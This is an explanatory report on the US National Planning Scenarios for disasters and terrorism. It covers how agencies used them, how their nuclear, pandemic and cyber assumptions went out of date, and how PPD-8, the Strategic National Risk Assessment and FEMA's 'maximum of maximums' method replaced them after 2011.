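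Planners outside DHS also used the scenarios. In 2008 US Northern Command (USNORTHCOM), the military command responsible for North America, wrote a plan for supporting civil authorities under orders that covered the hazards defined in the scenarios. The White House said in its 2007 homeland security strategy that the national guidelines used the scenarios to align preparedness efforts across the country.

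### A matrix for health call centres

The list could help a local service that had no part in writing it. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, wanted to know how community health call centres, such as nurse advice and poison lines, could help in a disaster. AHRQ's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support* includes a matrix of seven call-centre functions and all fifteen scenarios. For each scenario, the matrix lists the casualties, the evacuation and the care that victims would need. It then rates how well each function suits both the centres' expertise and the public's likely needs.

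Two functions received the same grade in every scenario. Call centres should refer people who need mental health care to other services, and mass public warnings are mainly a job for government and community leaders. The grades for the other five functions vary, and the table shows them in simplified wording.

| Scenario | Health information | Tracking illness and injury | Advice on symptoms | Quarantine support | Drug information |
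|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Best fit | Best fit | Best fit | Best fit | Little need |
| Plague | Best fit | Good fit | Good fit | Best fit | Best fit |
| Anthrax | Best fit | Good fit | Good fit | Unsuitable | Best fit |
| Food contamination | Best fit | Good fit | Good fit | Little need | Little need |
| Radiological attack | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Unsuitable | Little need |
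| Nuclear detonation | Good fit | Little need | Good fit | Unsuitable | Little need |
| Four chemical attacks, hurricane, foot-and-mouth disease | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Earthquake, bombings | Little need | Good fit | Good fit | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Cyberattack | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

A call centre manager could get practical guidance from this. Plague spreads from person to person, so staff could telephone people quarantined at home, which would not be needed after an anthrax attack. After either attack, the authorities would have to give out large quantities of drugs without the usual medical supervision, so callers would need help identifying pills and reporting side effects. AHRQ chose the first four scenarios in the table for detailed work and proposed strategies and tools for the ten combinations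 graded "best fit".

Without a common list, the agency would have had to write its own scenarios and persuade local services that they were reasonable. But it did not need all fifteen, because six have identical grades and nine would have produced every pattern in the matrix. Some of the grading also looks mechanical. Foot-and-mouth disease gets the same mark as a nerve-agent attack for advice on symptoms, although the foot-and-mouth scenario includes no human casualties.

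The matrix also shows that planners needed the same version of the scenarios as well as the same fifteen titles. It uses the 2004 death toll for the pandemic. The 2006 version more than doubled that toll, even for a moderate pandemic. A call centre working from the matrix and a hospital working from the 2006 text would therefore have prepared for very different pandemics, which is the problem the list was meant to prevent.

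### Deciding who leads

Agencies can agree in general terms to cooperate without settling who will be in charge, but a specific scenario makes that question harder to avoid. In February 2007 federal agencies rehearsed a joint response to an attack with improvised explosives. According to GAO, the Homeland Security Council concluded afterwards that the government had to define more clearly what the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security would each do. The council also concluded that the government had to decide when military forces could properly support a civilian response, and to reach a common understanding with state governors about federal and state roles.

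Britain used scenarios for the same purpose at local level. The UK government's *Choosing Your Responders* (2007) advised local agencies to walk through each risk scenario phase by phase and write down which agency would lead in each phase and at what points responsibility for warning and informing the public would pass from one agency to another. The lead agency often changes as an emergency develops, so naming one agency for each hazard would not be enough.

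Exercises in the United States often exposed disputes over roles that officials then failed to resolve. GAO reviewed the reports from 16 major federal exercises held between 2005 and 2008, and all 16 called for roles and responsibilities to be clarified. Some of these findings are to be expected, because exercises are meant to find problems and different scenarios raise different ones. But recommendations often lacked follow-up. After a cabinet-level pandemic exercise in February 2008, the report recommended that an interagency group work on combining public communications with policy, but it made nobody responsible for ensuring that this happened. The Homeland Security Council had no system for checking whether agencies made the changes it asked for.

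Mayer and Carafano gave the example of Paul McHale, the assistant defence secretary for homeland defence, who attended most of the important exercises and worked through the legal choice between deploying troops under federal command and deploying them under state governors. The administration later faced the same choice during Katrina. The earlier discussion presumably helped McHale, but Mayer and Carafano did not show that it led to a faster or better decision.

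### Measuring the results

Officials needed to measure capabilities against a target to find out whether all this made the country better prepared. DHS had promised target levels for October 2005. GAO's *Measuring Disaster Preparedness* (2011) explains that that year's hurricanes interrupted the department's plans for assessing capabilities. In October 2006 Congress required FEMA to produce clear, quantifiable measures, and in September 2007 FEMA issued a revised list of 37 target capabilities. In March 2011 FEMA still had not finished the measures for those capabilities, and GAO could not say when it would.

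FEMA had tried several substitutes. Between 2006 and 2008 it spent $15 million on a web-based system for collecting data on state capabilities, then abandoned it, partly because the data were not meaningful. The states' preparedness reports for 2007 were narratives with no common scale. Another tool measured whether governments followed the national system for managing incidents, not what they could do. A third covered only seven of the 37 capabilities.

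GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress* (2010) found that little had changed in the eighteen months since the 2009 audit. FEMA had budgeted about $58 million over three years for its main assessment efforts, but states still reported their own capabilities and could interpret the questions differently. FEMA officials defended the data as reliable overall and said sending people to verify them would cost too much. Those constraints are reasonable, but they left Congress with no good way to tell what had been achieved with the more than $34 billion it appropriated for preparedness grants between 2002 and 2010.

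FEMA's *Federal Preparedness Report* (2009) stated that the nation was "significantly better prepared for all hazards" than five years earlier, citing progress towards national priorities and in building capabilities. This was evidence of activity, some of which was probably useful. But as GAO pointed out, the report also acknowledged that assessing capabilities was among the least mature parts of the preparedness system. Without target levels, a state could show that it had more equipment or trained staff than before, but not that it had enough.

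None of these audits and reports shows that the common list improved the response to a real disaster. They were not designed to test this, so they do not rule out an effect, and a dedicated study may exist. The most direct evidence of benefit comes from state officials who had taken part in a national exercise. They told GAO that the exercise let them test local plans and meet federal staff and responders from neighbouring areas before an emergency. Those contacts are valuable, but an exercise based on a different scenario could have produced them too.

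Performance in exercises is also an imperfect guide to performance in a disaster. During TOPOFF 4, a governor's helicopter landed in a contaminated area and did not go through the decontamination that a real landing would have required. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would need to compare how well two groups of similar places coped with a comparable emergency, one that had planned and trained with the scenarios and one that had not. This is difficult because catastrophes are rare. FEMA's records made it harder. In 2009 its database of corrective actions did not include lessons from real emergencies, so nobody could use it to check whether a problem found in an exercise had recurred in a disaster.

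## How the scenarios' assumptions went out of date

Agencies could build plans and exercises on the fifteen scenarios because the list stayed the same for years. Meanwhile, official advice on radioactive fallout changed, a pandemic killed more than a million Americans, and thieves began stealing billions of dollars over the internet. How much this matters depends on which part of the scenarios was not updated.

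A fixed list of scenarios can leave out new dangers. The figures in a scenario can also become outdated, even when the event is still worth planning for. In 2020, planners still had good reason to prepare for pandemic influenza, but not to assume that it would kill 87,000 people. The template can become outdated too. Every scenario had to use the same headings, which suited an event that happens in one place and injures the people there.

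### The nuclear casualty figures

The analysts for the Department of Energy and Sandia National Laboratories, a federal weapons laboratory, knew that their estimate of nuclear casualties was too high. Their computer code could not model people taking cover or leaving the area, so they assumed that everyone in the path of the fallout, the radioactive dust that settles downwind, would stay there unsheltered for 96 hours. *National Planning Scenarios* describes this as "certainly not a recommended protective action".

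The analysts estimated 190,167 deaths from radiation, based on 24 hours of exposure, and 14,623 from the blast. They used 96 hours of exposure to estimate later cancers, about 24,600 of them fatal. Using 24 hours instead of 96 makes little difference to the early deaths, because most casualties receive their dose within about ten hours. The code's assumption that everyone was outdoors matters much more. On a normal working day only about 15 per cent of people are outdoors, and surrounding city buildings may reduce a person's dose to 20 to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The analysts called this outdoor assumption "VERY conservative" and presented the totals as an upper limit.

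Their appendix also contains the data needed to work out how much shelter helps. Fallout decays quickly, with the dose rate dropping tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. A person standing in it receives 55 per cent of the total possible dose in the first hour, 80 per cent by the end of the first day and 83 per cent by the end of the second. For someone who shelters and then leaves:

share of total dose = (share delivered before leaving × fraction that passes through the building) + share delivered while leaving

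A basement lets through 5 to 10 per cent of the radiation from fallout. Someone who spends a day in one and takes up to another day to get out of the area receives at most 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.03, or 11 per cent of the total. The analysts' example with three days of similar shelter gave almost the same answer, so the extra two days add very little protection. A wooden house lets through 30 to 60 per cent, which gives a total of 27 to 51 per cent, still less than a person in the open receives in the first hour.

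The working group added a second table of "realistic" results, with about 99,000 deaths, including deaths from cancer many years later. About 8,600 people die within minutes and 85,000 within eight weeks. The table allows for the protection that buildings give against the blast and the initial burst of radiation, and it assumes that 90 per cent of the people in the worst-affected areas leave over the course of a day. The group based these results on the first calculation, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on weapons tests, without a computer model to support them. It warned readers not to compare the two tables directly because they count injuries differently, so the difference of 91,000 deaths does not measure how many lives realistic behaviour would save. Neither table shows what would happen if most people stayed indoors for the first day.

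Since 2009, federal planning guidance for a nuclear detonation has advised people to get inside the nearest solid building, preferably in the basement or near the centre, and to stay there for roughly the first day unless officials tell them to leave. The 2006 scenario often mentions sheltering, but nearly always as one option alongside evacuation. In its summary, 250,000 people are told to shelter and more than a million leave the cities on their own initiative. Preventing much of that exodus is one of the main tasks under the later guidance.

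The unrealistic assumption also hid the value of faster public warnings. If a calculation excludes sheltering, a faster warning prevents no deaths in it, even if it would prevent many in a real city. The working group wrote more than once that a fast, sound decision to shelter or evacuate would reduce the harm more than anything else. A planner who took only the casualty figures from the scenario would have missed this and ordered burn beds and radiation drugs.

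Some of the other inputs were old when the text appeared. The table of city densities came from the 1990 census, taken sixteen years earlier. It lists Phoenix's population as 983,000, but by 2020 it was about 1.6 million.

### Influenza and COVID-19

The working group heavily revised the influenza scenario. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions*, a copy of the summaries in Bea's 2005 briefing, gives the early figures of 87,000 deaths, 300,000 people in hospital and a cost of $70 billion to $160 billion. These figures closely resemble those in a 1999 study by Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which estimated 89,000 to 207,000 deaths and $71 billion to $167 billion in costs. If that study was the source, the scenario included the full range for cost but only the low end of the range for deaths.

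The 2006 version credits Meltzer's method but assumes that 30 per cent of the population falls ill, the rate in each of the twentieth century's three influenza pandemics. Its moderate case is modelled on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and its severe case on that of 1918. In a population of 300 million, 90 million people fall ill, and in the severe case about 2 per cent of them die, for a total of 1.9 million deaths.

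COVID-19 is not a direct test of these values because it was not influenza. But it was the pandemic the country had to manage, and the influenza scenario was the only national scenario planners had for a naturally occurring human disease.

| | Influenza scenario, 2006 | COVID-19 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people affected | 30 per cent fall ill in one wave | About 58 per cent had been infected by February 2022, judging by blood tests |
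| Death rate | 0.2 to 2 per cent of the ill, if untreated | Roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of those infected in 2020 |
| Total deaths | 209,000 or 1.9 million | More than 1.1 million by May 2023 |
| Time from infection to symptoms | 1 to 4 days | About 5 days at first, sometimes up to 14 |
| People infected by each case | 2 | 2 to 3 at first, more with later variants |
| First vaccine | After 3 to 6 months | 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence |
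| Pace of vaccination | 0.25 to 1 per cent of the population a month | About 30 per cent fully vaccinated within five months |
| Course | Two waves within a year, with outbreaks of 6 to 8 weeks in each community | Repeated waves over more than two years |

The COVID-19 death toll was between the totals projected in the two cases, which is a good argument for having written two. The country had passed the early version's projected total by mid-May 2020.

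Hospital planners need to know how many patients will need beds at once more than how many will die. The moderate case requires about 155,000 hospital beds in the peak week, and the severe case 1.7 million. In January 2022, at the highest peak of the pandemic, about 160,000 people with COVID-19 were in American hospitals. The moderate case's bed estimate was almost exactly right, although COVID-19 killed more than five times as many people as that case projected. This is mostly because the scenario compresses each wave into about three months, whereas hospitals treated COVID-19 patients for years. A hospital that had prepared for the moderate peak might have had enough beds, but it would have had no plan for staff who had to keep working at that pace into a second and third winter.

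The working group considered closing schools, cancelling gatherings and wearing masks to be of "uncertain value", although it correctly expected many communities to do these things anyway. Its doubt was reasonable, since researchers still dispute how much each measure slowed COVID-19. But the scenario underestimated the scale of the disruption. It compares staying home from school and work to "snow days", whereas many American children did not return to their classrooms for a year. To illustrate the cost, the group supposed that economic activity would halve for the two worst weeks of each of two waves, for a loss of $450 billion, while the relief act that Congress passed in March 2020 was alone worth about $2.2 trillion.

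The 2006 text also recognised that people without symptoms could spread influenza. It argued that, because of this and the short incubation period, quarantining people who had been exposed would probably achieve little. In April 2020 the CDC gave spread without symptoms as a reason for the general public to cover their faces. Officials had known for years that influenza could spread this way, but had drawn only one practical conclusion from it. The argument against quarantine is also weaker when there are five days between infection and symptoms, because health workers have more time to find someone's contacts before they become infectious.

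The clearest omission was large-scale testing. The working group wrote that doctors would diagnose most influenza cases from symptoms, because rapid tests were not sensitive enough and more definitive testing would soon overwhelm the laboratories. With COVID-19, governments wanted to test tens of millions of people, including many who felt well. Testing on that scale would be a new row in the requirements table described earlier. The group might have noticed the gap without predicting COVID-19 if it had asked what a pandemic of a different virus would require. SARS, another coronavirus, had caused an epidemic as recently as 2003, but the text mentions it only as a lesson in communicating with the public.

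### A cyberattack without casualties

The cyber scenario takes up five pages, compared with more than forty for the nuclear one. An attacker spends years preparing and then disrupts internet services on and off for months, mainly to undermine public confidence in online banking and commerce. The summary lists no direct casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early version reprinted by Brookings, an attack on the financial system costs only "millions of dollars". The 2006 text does not explain the increase or show how either figure was estimated.

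Single attacks have since cost far more. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, did more than $10 billion in damage. The attack left several large companies, including a shipping line and a drug manufacturer, unable to operate normally for weeks. UnitedHealth, a health insurer, put the cost of a 2024 attack on its payments subsidiary at about $3 billion. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (Greig, 2026; Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

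The North Korean group that stole from Binance also took $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Greig cited an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period. Nobody could have included such thefts in the 2006 estimate, because the first cryptocurrency, Bitcoin, did not exist until 2009.

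These comparisons show that the scenario's cost figure has the wrong order of magnitude, but they measure different kinds of harm. The scenario is about disruption, so NotPetya is a much closer match than a theft. The money stolen from Binance changed hands, and companies froze about $3 billion of it within days. Binance closed for several days and replaced its customers' coins from its reserves. A theft of this size might require almost nothing from an emergency manager, while a far less expensive attack on a hospital's computers could mean diverting ambulances and postponing operations. Even a current figure in the cost column would therefore be a poor guide to what responders would have to do.

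The claim that there would be no direct casualties has held up better than the cost estimate. The working group said that disruption to hospitals, emergency services or control systems might have "limited fatal consequences". A British hospital trust later concluded that a delayed blood test, caused by a 2024 cyberattack on a laboratory company, had contributed to a patient's death. That one death is consistent with the 2006 wording. But the scenario does not estimate how many operations would be cancelled or emergency departments closed, so planners cannot use it to calculate how much extra care other hospitals would have to provide.

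The template contributed to this. Its summary box has fields for casualties, infrastructure damage, evacuations, contamination, cost, the potential for multiple events and recovery time. For the cyberattack, three of the seven fields contain "none" or "none directly", and the infrastructure damage field contains only the word "cyber". Under "victim care", the group wrote mainly about government assurances that the internet was still safe for business. The template has no heading for which other services would fail, in what order or after how many hours. The contamination field also suited the influenza scenario poorly. The virus did not contaminate an area the way fallout does, so the field was filled in with "isolation of ill persons".

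The template also has no heading for damage done by the response. The introduction includes a brief warning that closing the border with Canada or Mexico might cost more than it would save. Similar questions about schools, businesses, churches and care homes were among the hardest that officials faced during COVID-19. A scenario writer could have discussed such questions under "economic impact", but the format did not require it.

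### How the old figures stayed in use

The working group replaced the figure of 87,000 pandemic deaths in 2006, but people were still citing it fourteen years later. *Triggered Collapse, Part 5*, an article in DomPrep, a trade publication for emergency managers, called the scenario's assumptions "irresponsibly optimistic" and said references to the scenario usually gave 87,000 casualties. Its author submitted the series at the end of 2019, and the editors published the later parts early because of COVID-19, so this criticism of the outdated figure reached readers during a real pandemic.

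The article contrasted it with a 2006 federal plan that projected between 200,000 and 2 million deaths, almost exactly the figures for the two cases in the 2006 scenario. The article also criticized the scenarios for ignoring lawlessness and the collapse of supply chains. But in the severe case of the 2006 version, food and fuel run short, people riot at some vaccination clinics, and thieves hijack trucks carrying vaccine. A footnote there adds that research on disasters gives no reason to expect mass panic if people have credible information and something useful to do. The footnote was closer than the article to what happened in 2020. Shoppers emptied some shelves that March, but trucks continued to deliver food.

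The mistake is understandable. According to DomPrep, the influenza scenario had no official public version, only abbreviated copies and older full texts on state websites. Restricting the official text did little to keep the scenarios secret, but it left outsiders using whichever version they found, with no official copy to check it against.

Other organisations also copied the numbers into their own documents. The health call centre matrix and the Brookings table both used the 2004 pandemic toll. Corrections to the original do not reach such copies unless someone keeps a list of them, or each copy states which version it used and when that version expires. The Brookings table, unlike many copies, cites its source and date, but readers cannot tell from it that a later version exists.

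No one was clearly responsible for the next revision. The introduction to the 2006 text says that "refinement and revision over time will be necessary", but it does not name an office to do this or set a date. The Homeland Security Council, which had run the working group, had a small White House staff, which President Obama merged with the National Security Council's staff in 2009. FEMA ran exercises and assessments that used the scenarios. An agency that uses a document has some interest in its accuracy, but it also has plans and training materials that a revision would make obsolete.

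The White House's February 2006 report on Katrina told the government to "revise the planning scenarios to make them more challenging". The DomPrep article quoted this recommendation and concluded that little had come of it. That is too harsh for influenza, where the severe case published in March 2006 had more than twenty times as many deaths as the early version. It may be fair for the hurricane scenario, which in 2006 still had 1,000 deaths, fewer than Katrina had caused.

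### What imagining a scenario does to judgement

Stale scenarios might also distort how likely people think the listed events are. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more probable. They usually explain this by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. An official who rehearses the same fifteen events for years might overestimate how likely they are and underestimate the likelihood of other events.

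Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested in two experiments whether imagining an event makes people expect it more. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory considered it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, which had no additional effect.

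Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked some householders to imagine themselves enjoying cable television and gave others only information about it. About 47 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the second.

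These experiments are suggestive, but the participants imagined familiar events, mostly once and briefly. None was an emergency planner working through a detailed catastrophe with colleagues and maps. The lack of an effect on the football record also shows that the result can depend on how the researcher asks the question. A distorted sense of probability would do harm only when officials decided which gaps to close first, because the capabilities themselves did not depend on probability.

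Some advocates of scenario planning recommend several contrasting scenarios to counter the bias. In experiments Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993, working with multiple scenarios led management students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, a sign that they had become less overconfident. If this held for emergency planners, the two influenza cases would have been better for their judgement than a single toll of 87,000.

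Later research with professionals found something different. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes workshops on transport infrastructure, where projects take years to build and last for decades. The participants came from companies and public agencies that intended to use the results in their own planning. Two to six days before a workshop, and before seeing any of the four scenarios, each participant judged whether to invest in each of several pieces of infrastructure. The researchers could then compare these answers with the participants' judgements after working with the scenarios.

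The research paper *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions*, which the three wrote with Mahender Singh, reports three such field experiments. The experts came to favour an investment more if it proved useful in a scenario they had worked with, and less if it did not. Using multiple scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall.

This result is more relevant to the fifteen scenarios than the student experiments are, because the participants were experts making the kind of decision that capability planning requires. It suggests that the choice of scenarios can influence spending even when nobody treats them as forecasts. Officials would probably value decontamination equipment more after a workshop on a chemical attack, and generators more after one on a long power failure. If the list has no power failure, no workshop would raise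 their opinion of generators. But the evidence is still limited. The researchers noted in MIT Sloan Management Review that there have been only a few experiments on scenario planning, and that their conclusions conflict.

### Regular updating

In *Updating the National Planning Scenarios*, Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller (2012) recommended replacing one-off revisions with a flexible, repeated process that would adapt the scenarios to the differing needs of federal, state and local governments. They argued that choosing a credible set of scenarios may be a "wicked problem", a term the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in the 1970s for problems that have no formula for a solution and that people judge according to their own values and goals. On this view, even a careful working group could not have produced a permanent list, and the government should have expected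 to keep revising it.

The idea of a wicked problem is useful for thinking about which events belong on the list, because the dispute over the twelve attack scenarios was partly about values and more data would not have ended it. The idea is less useful for thinking about the scenarios' outdated numbers. Officials did not need to agree on their goals to replace 1990 census figures or to tell states that the figure of 87,000 was obsolete.

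Defenders of a fixed list can argue that the scenarios went out of date because they weren't revised, not because the method was flawed. The working group had warned that they would need revision. The influenza scenario supports this argument, because the group overhauled its figures within about two years while keeping its title and place on the list. A similar revision of the nuclear scenario was possible once analysts had software that could model people taking shelter.

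The defence is weaker for the list of scenarios and the template they share. An office that updates fifteen sets of figures every few years can do its job perfectly without ever asking whether to add a sixteenth scenario. To catch a missing event, it would also need to invite proposals from outside and test them against the existing scenarios. Changing the template would be harder still, because the office would have to rewrite every scenario and planners could no longer compare new versions with old ones heading by heading.

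Updating the scenarios also has drawbacks, since both the federal plans and the comparison of exercises over time needed a stable list. A fixed revision date, perhaps every five years to match the exercise programme, would leave time for both. Cities could repeat an old scenario to measure progress and use the new one to decide what to buy. But each revision creates another superseded version. The 87,000 figure confused people because the government had revised the influenza scenario without recalling or correcting the earlier copies. Whoever issues a new version therefore also has to publish it openly and tell users of the old one to stop using it.

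## What replaced the list after 2011

The Obama administration stopped basing national planning on the fifteen scenarios in 2011 instead of revising them. It began using a risk assessment to identify which events mattered, and FEMA began setting targets based on the worst case it could find for each kind of emergency work.

Capability-based planning continued after 2011, but without the fixed national list of scenarios that everyone had started from. The scenarios had been the first step of capability-based planning since 2004, so the common claim that it replaced them is mistaken. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, a briefing of October 2011, explains that the old and new policies both used the method and that the new one relied less on scenarios. It also cites FEMA's definition of capability-based planning, which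 includes analysing a wide range of scenarios to find out what capabilities are needed.

### Presidential Policy Directive 8

President Obama signed the new policy, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* (2011), on 30 March. It cancelled the 2003 preparedness directive and all but one paragraph of that directive's 2007 annex. Existing agency plans stayed in force until withdrawn or replaced. PPD-8 does not mention the fifteen scenarios.

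Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to write a new National Preparedness Goal. The goal had to define the "core capabilities" needed for the types of incident that pose the greatest risk, so the choice of events now depended on risk. PPD-8 also reorganised federal planning, which under the 2007 annex had required a chain of plans for each of eight scenario sets, into one framework for each of five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Planners could add an annex where a threat had unusual requirements.

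The second edition of the *National Preparedness Goal* (2015) lists 32 core capabilities, compared with 37 on the last version of the Target Capabilities List. Cybersecurity has its own entry, which it lacked in 2005. Mass prophylaxis no longer has its own entry and comes under public health and medical services. The 2015 edition also added firefighting, which the 2011 edition had left out even though the risk assessment behind it included wildfire. Evidently a list can omit an obvious capability whether or not it starts from fixed scenarios.

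Scenarios also remained in the Goal. Its response and recovery capabilities are based on the impact of a series of cascading incidents, with planning factors drawn from a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service noticed that a draft of the 2011 edition called this a "meta-scenario". The final text called it a "no-notice, cascading incident", but officials may still have used the meta-scenario as their template.

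Some specialists thought PPD-8 discarded too much earlier work. Mayer and McNeill (2011), in *Two Steps Backward*, approved of its emphasis on capabilities, which they found nearly identical to that of the old policy, but complained that it ignored seven years of work on the Target Capabilities List and related guidance. Mayer had helped run that earlier programme. The complaint is fair for the capability lists but less so for the plans, which PPD-8 kept in force. Kahan (2014), in *Preparedness Revisited*, judged that the 2003 directive had accomplished much but had stalled, and the unfinished plans and measures of 2009 to 2011 support his judgement.

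### The Strategic National Risk Assessment

The Department of Homeland Security carried out a Strategic National Risk Assessment, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department, to find out which incidents posed the greatest risk. The department's public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 "national-level events". Nine are natural, four are accidents and ten are hostile acts, so attacks make up less than half of the list, compared with twelve of the fifteen scenarios. The list has separate entries for floods, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, solar storms, dam failures and nuclear reactor accidents, the last of which the 2004 working group had deliberately left out.

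Many events have a threshold, a minimum loss that makes them national:

- A flood, hurricane, earthquake or wildfire must cause more than $100 million in direct economic losses.
- A bombing or armed assault must kill or injure at least one person.
- A cyberattack on data must cost at least $1 billion. One with physical effects must kill someone or cost at least $100 million.
- Accidental food contamination must put at least 100 people in hospital and require a response in more than one state.

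DHS set no threshold for some events, including nuclear and biological attacks, because in its view an event with few casualties could still become a national event through its psychological effect. It never treated a sum of money as equivalent to a number of deaths. The list includes only events with a distinct beginning and end, so it leaves out slow trends and chronic problems such as car accidents.

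The assessment expressed likelihood as the number of events expected per year. For each event, analysts gave a best estimate with low and high bounds, drawing on historical records, government models and expert judgement. They estimated six kinds of harm separately, including deaths, direct costs and psychological distress, and did not combine them into a single score. Where the data were too poor, as for severe solar storms, they described the risk in words.

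In 2005 the department had said that the probability of an attack was too uncertain to use. The 2011 assessment reported only differences large enough to hold despite that uncertainty, roughly those of an order of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that floods kill 40 people in an average year and one type of attack would kill 100,000. If the attack happens once in 1,000 years, it kills an average of 100 people a year, more than floods do, but if it happens once in 10,000 years, the average is only 10. An analyst who does not know which frequency is right cannot say which risk is greater.

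Unlike the fifteen scenarios, the assessment therefore provided a rough basis for deciding which gaps to close first. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings*, it was the country's first national risk assessment, and one of its central goals was to compare attacks with natural and accidental hazards.

The risk assessment could not do everything the scenarios had done, because its events were categories. "A hurricane that causes more than $100 million in losses" covers both a storm that damages one town and a storm like Katrina. Analysts can estimate how often such hurricanes occur, but planners can't use the category to work out how many hospital beds they would need. A scenario gives them enough detail to do that, but the chance of that exact event is close to zero, so its frequency means little until someone decides which similar events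 it represents. A government that wants to set both priorities and target levels therefore needs a risk estimate and at least one scenario.

The results were also mostly classified. The public summary lists hurricanes, pandemics and cyberattacks as serious risks, which emergency managers probably already knew. The Congressional Research Service considered these findings too broad to help much in identifying capabilities. In 2006 a state official could find the full text of the earthquake scenario online and use it in calculations, but in 2012 the official could not see the estimated frequency or death toll of earthquakes in the new assessment.

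Andrew Janca, a FEMA employee, gave one of the hidden figures in a letter to congressional committee staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it was low. According to Janca (2020), the assessment's influenza pandemic would kill between 77,000 and 230,000 people, or 83,000 to 250,000 after adjustment for population growth. That range includes the moderate case in the 2006 scenario but is far below both the severe case and the actual toll of COVID-19. Changing the method had not produced a better planning assumption. The public summary did advise planners to consider diseases other than influenza with pandemic potential, advice that was missing from the fifteen scenarios.

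DHS revised the list, as it had intended. The 2011 summary listed power grid failure, plant disease and transport system failure as candidates for later editions, and the 2015 Goal includes transport failures among the main findings. The *2015 SNRA Findings* (2015) also covered conditions, including climate change, that could change the country's needs more than five years ahead. This partly answered Caudle's complaint that homeland planners had no planning horizons. In 2016 the department asked RAND to design another national assessment. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) set out a method intended to address GAO's criticisms of the department's earlier strategic reviews.

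### The maximum of maximums

FEMA was meanwhile changing how it set target levels. Two weeks before Obama signed PPD-8, FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, told the Senate that the agency was basing its assumptions for catastrophes on worst cases. Fugate (2011) explained in *Catastrophic Preparedness* that these cases would be severe enough to force unconventional solutions, and that planners would concentrate on saving lives and stabilising communities in the first 72 hours.

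FEMA called the method the "maximum of maximums", a term from weather modelling. Lahey's 2013 article *Maximum of Maximums* reports how Timothy Manning, a FEMA deputy administrator, described it. FEMA identified 13 activities that every major response needs, such as evacuation and sheltering. It then modelled several disasters, including a Category 5 hurricane in Miami, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Pacific coast and a nuclear attack on New York, and, for each activity, found which disaster required the most of it.

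The hurricane created the greatest need for shelter. About three million households would have to leave, and as many as five million people might need somewhere to stay. Manning's figures for the other disasters were 1.6 million, one million and 600,000. FEMA therefore worked towards shelter for five million people. Manning's examples use the single largest value, which is the maximum rule applied to a few extreme events, although at one point he spoke of averaging the larger values.

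The article's figure of more than two million deaths from the Pacific earthquake is not credible. FEMA's later planning for the same fault assumed about 13,000. Such an error matters more under this method than in a list of fifteen scenarios, because one inflated number can set the national target for body recovery or medical care.

The finished planning case combines the worst demands of several disasters. Its shelter target comes from Florida, while its decontamination target would presumably come from New York. This makes it simpler to use than fifteen separate scenarios, and harsher than any of them. But it gives planners no sequence of events to follow, so they face none of the decisions that officials had to make in the plague and anthrax scenarios.

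| | Fifteen scenarios | Strategic National Risk Assessment | Maximum of maximums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2004 to 2006 | 2011, updated 2015 | From about 2011 |
| Events | 12 attacks, 3 natural | 10 hostile acts, 9 natural, 4 accidents | Several extreme disasters, combined |
| Form | A story with fixed consequences | A type of event, often with a minimum loss | The largest demand for each of 13 activities |
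| Likelihood | Not ranked | Events per year, with low and high bounds | Not used to set the quantities |
| Best suited to | Working out tasks and decisions | Comparing risks | Setting target levels |

FEMA made the approach a condition of its preparedness grants, so every state and territory and about 30 of the largest cities had to estimate their own worst cases through a process called the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). Manning gave the example of a city that might have to search for 4,000 missing people but has enough rescuers for only 500. The city would arrange in advance for other cities and states to help find the remaining 3,500. FEMA also did this nationally, finding places that none of its specialised urban rescue teams could reach in time and making it possible for private mine-rescue teams to work there.

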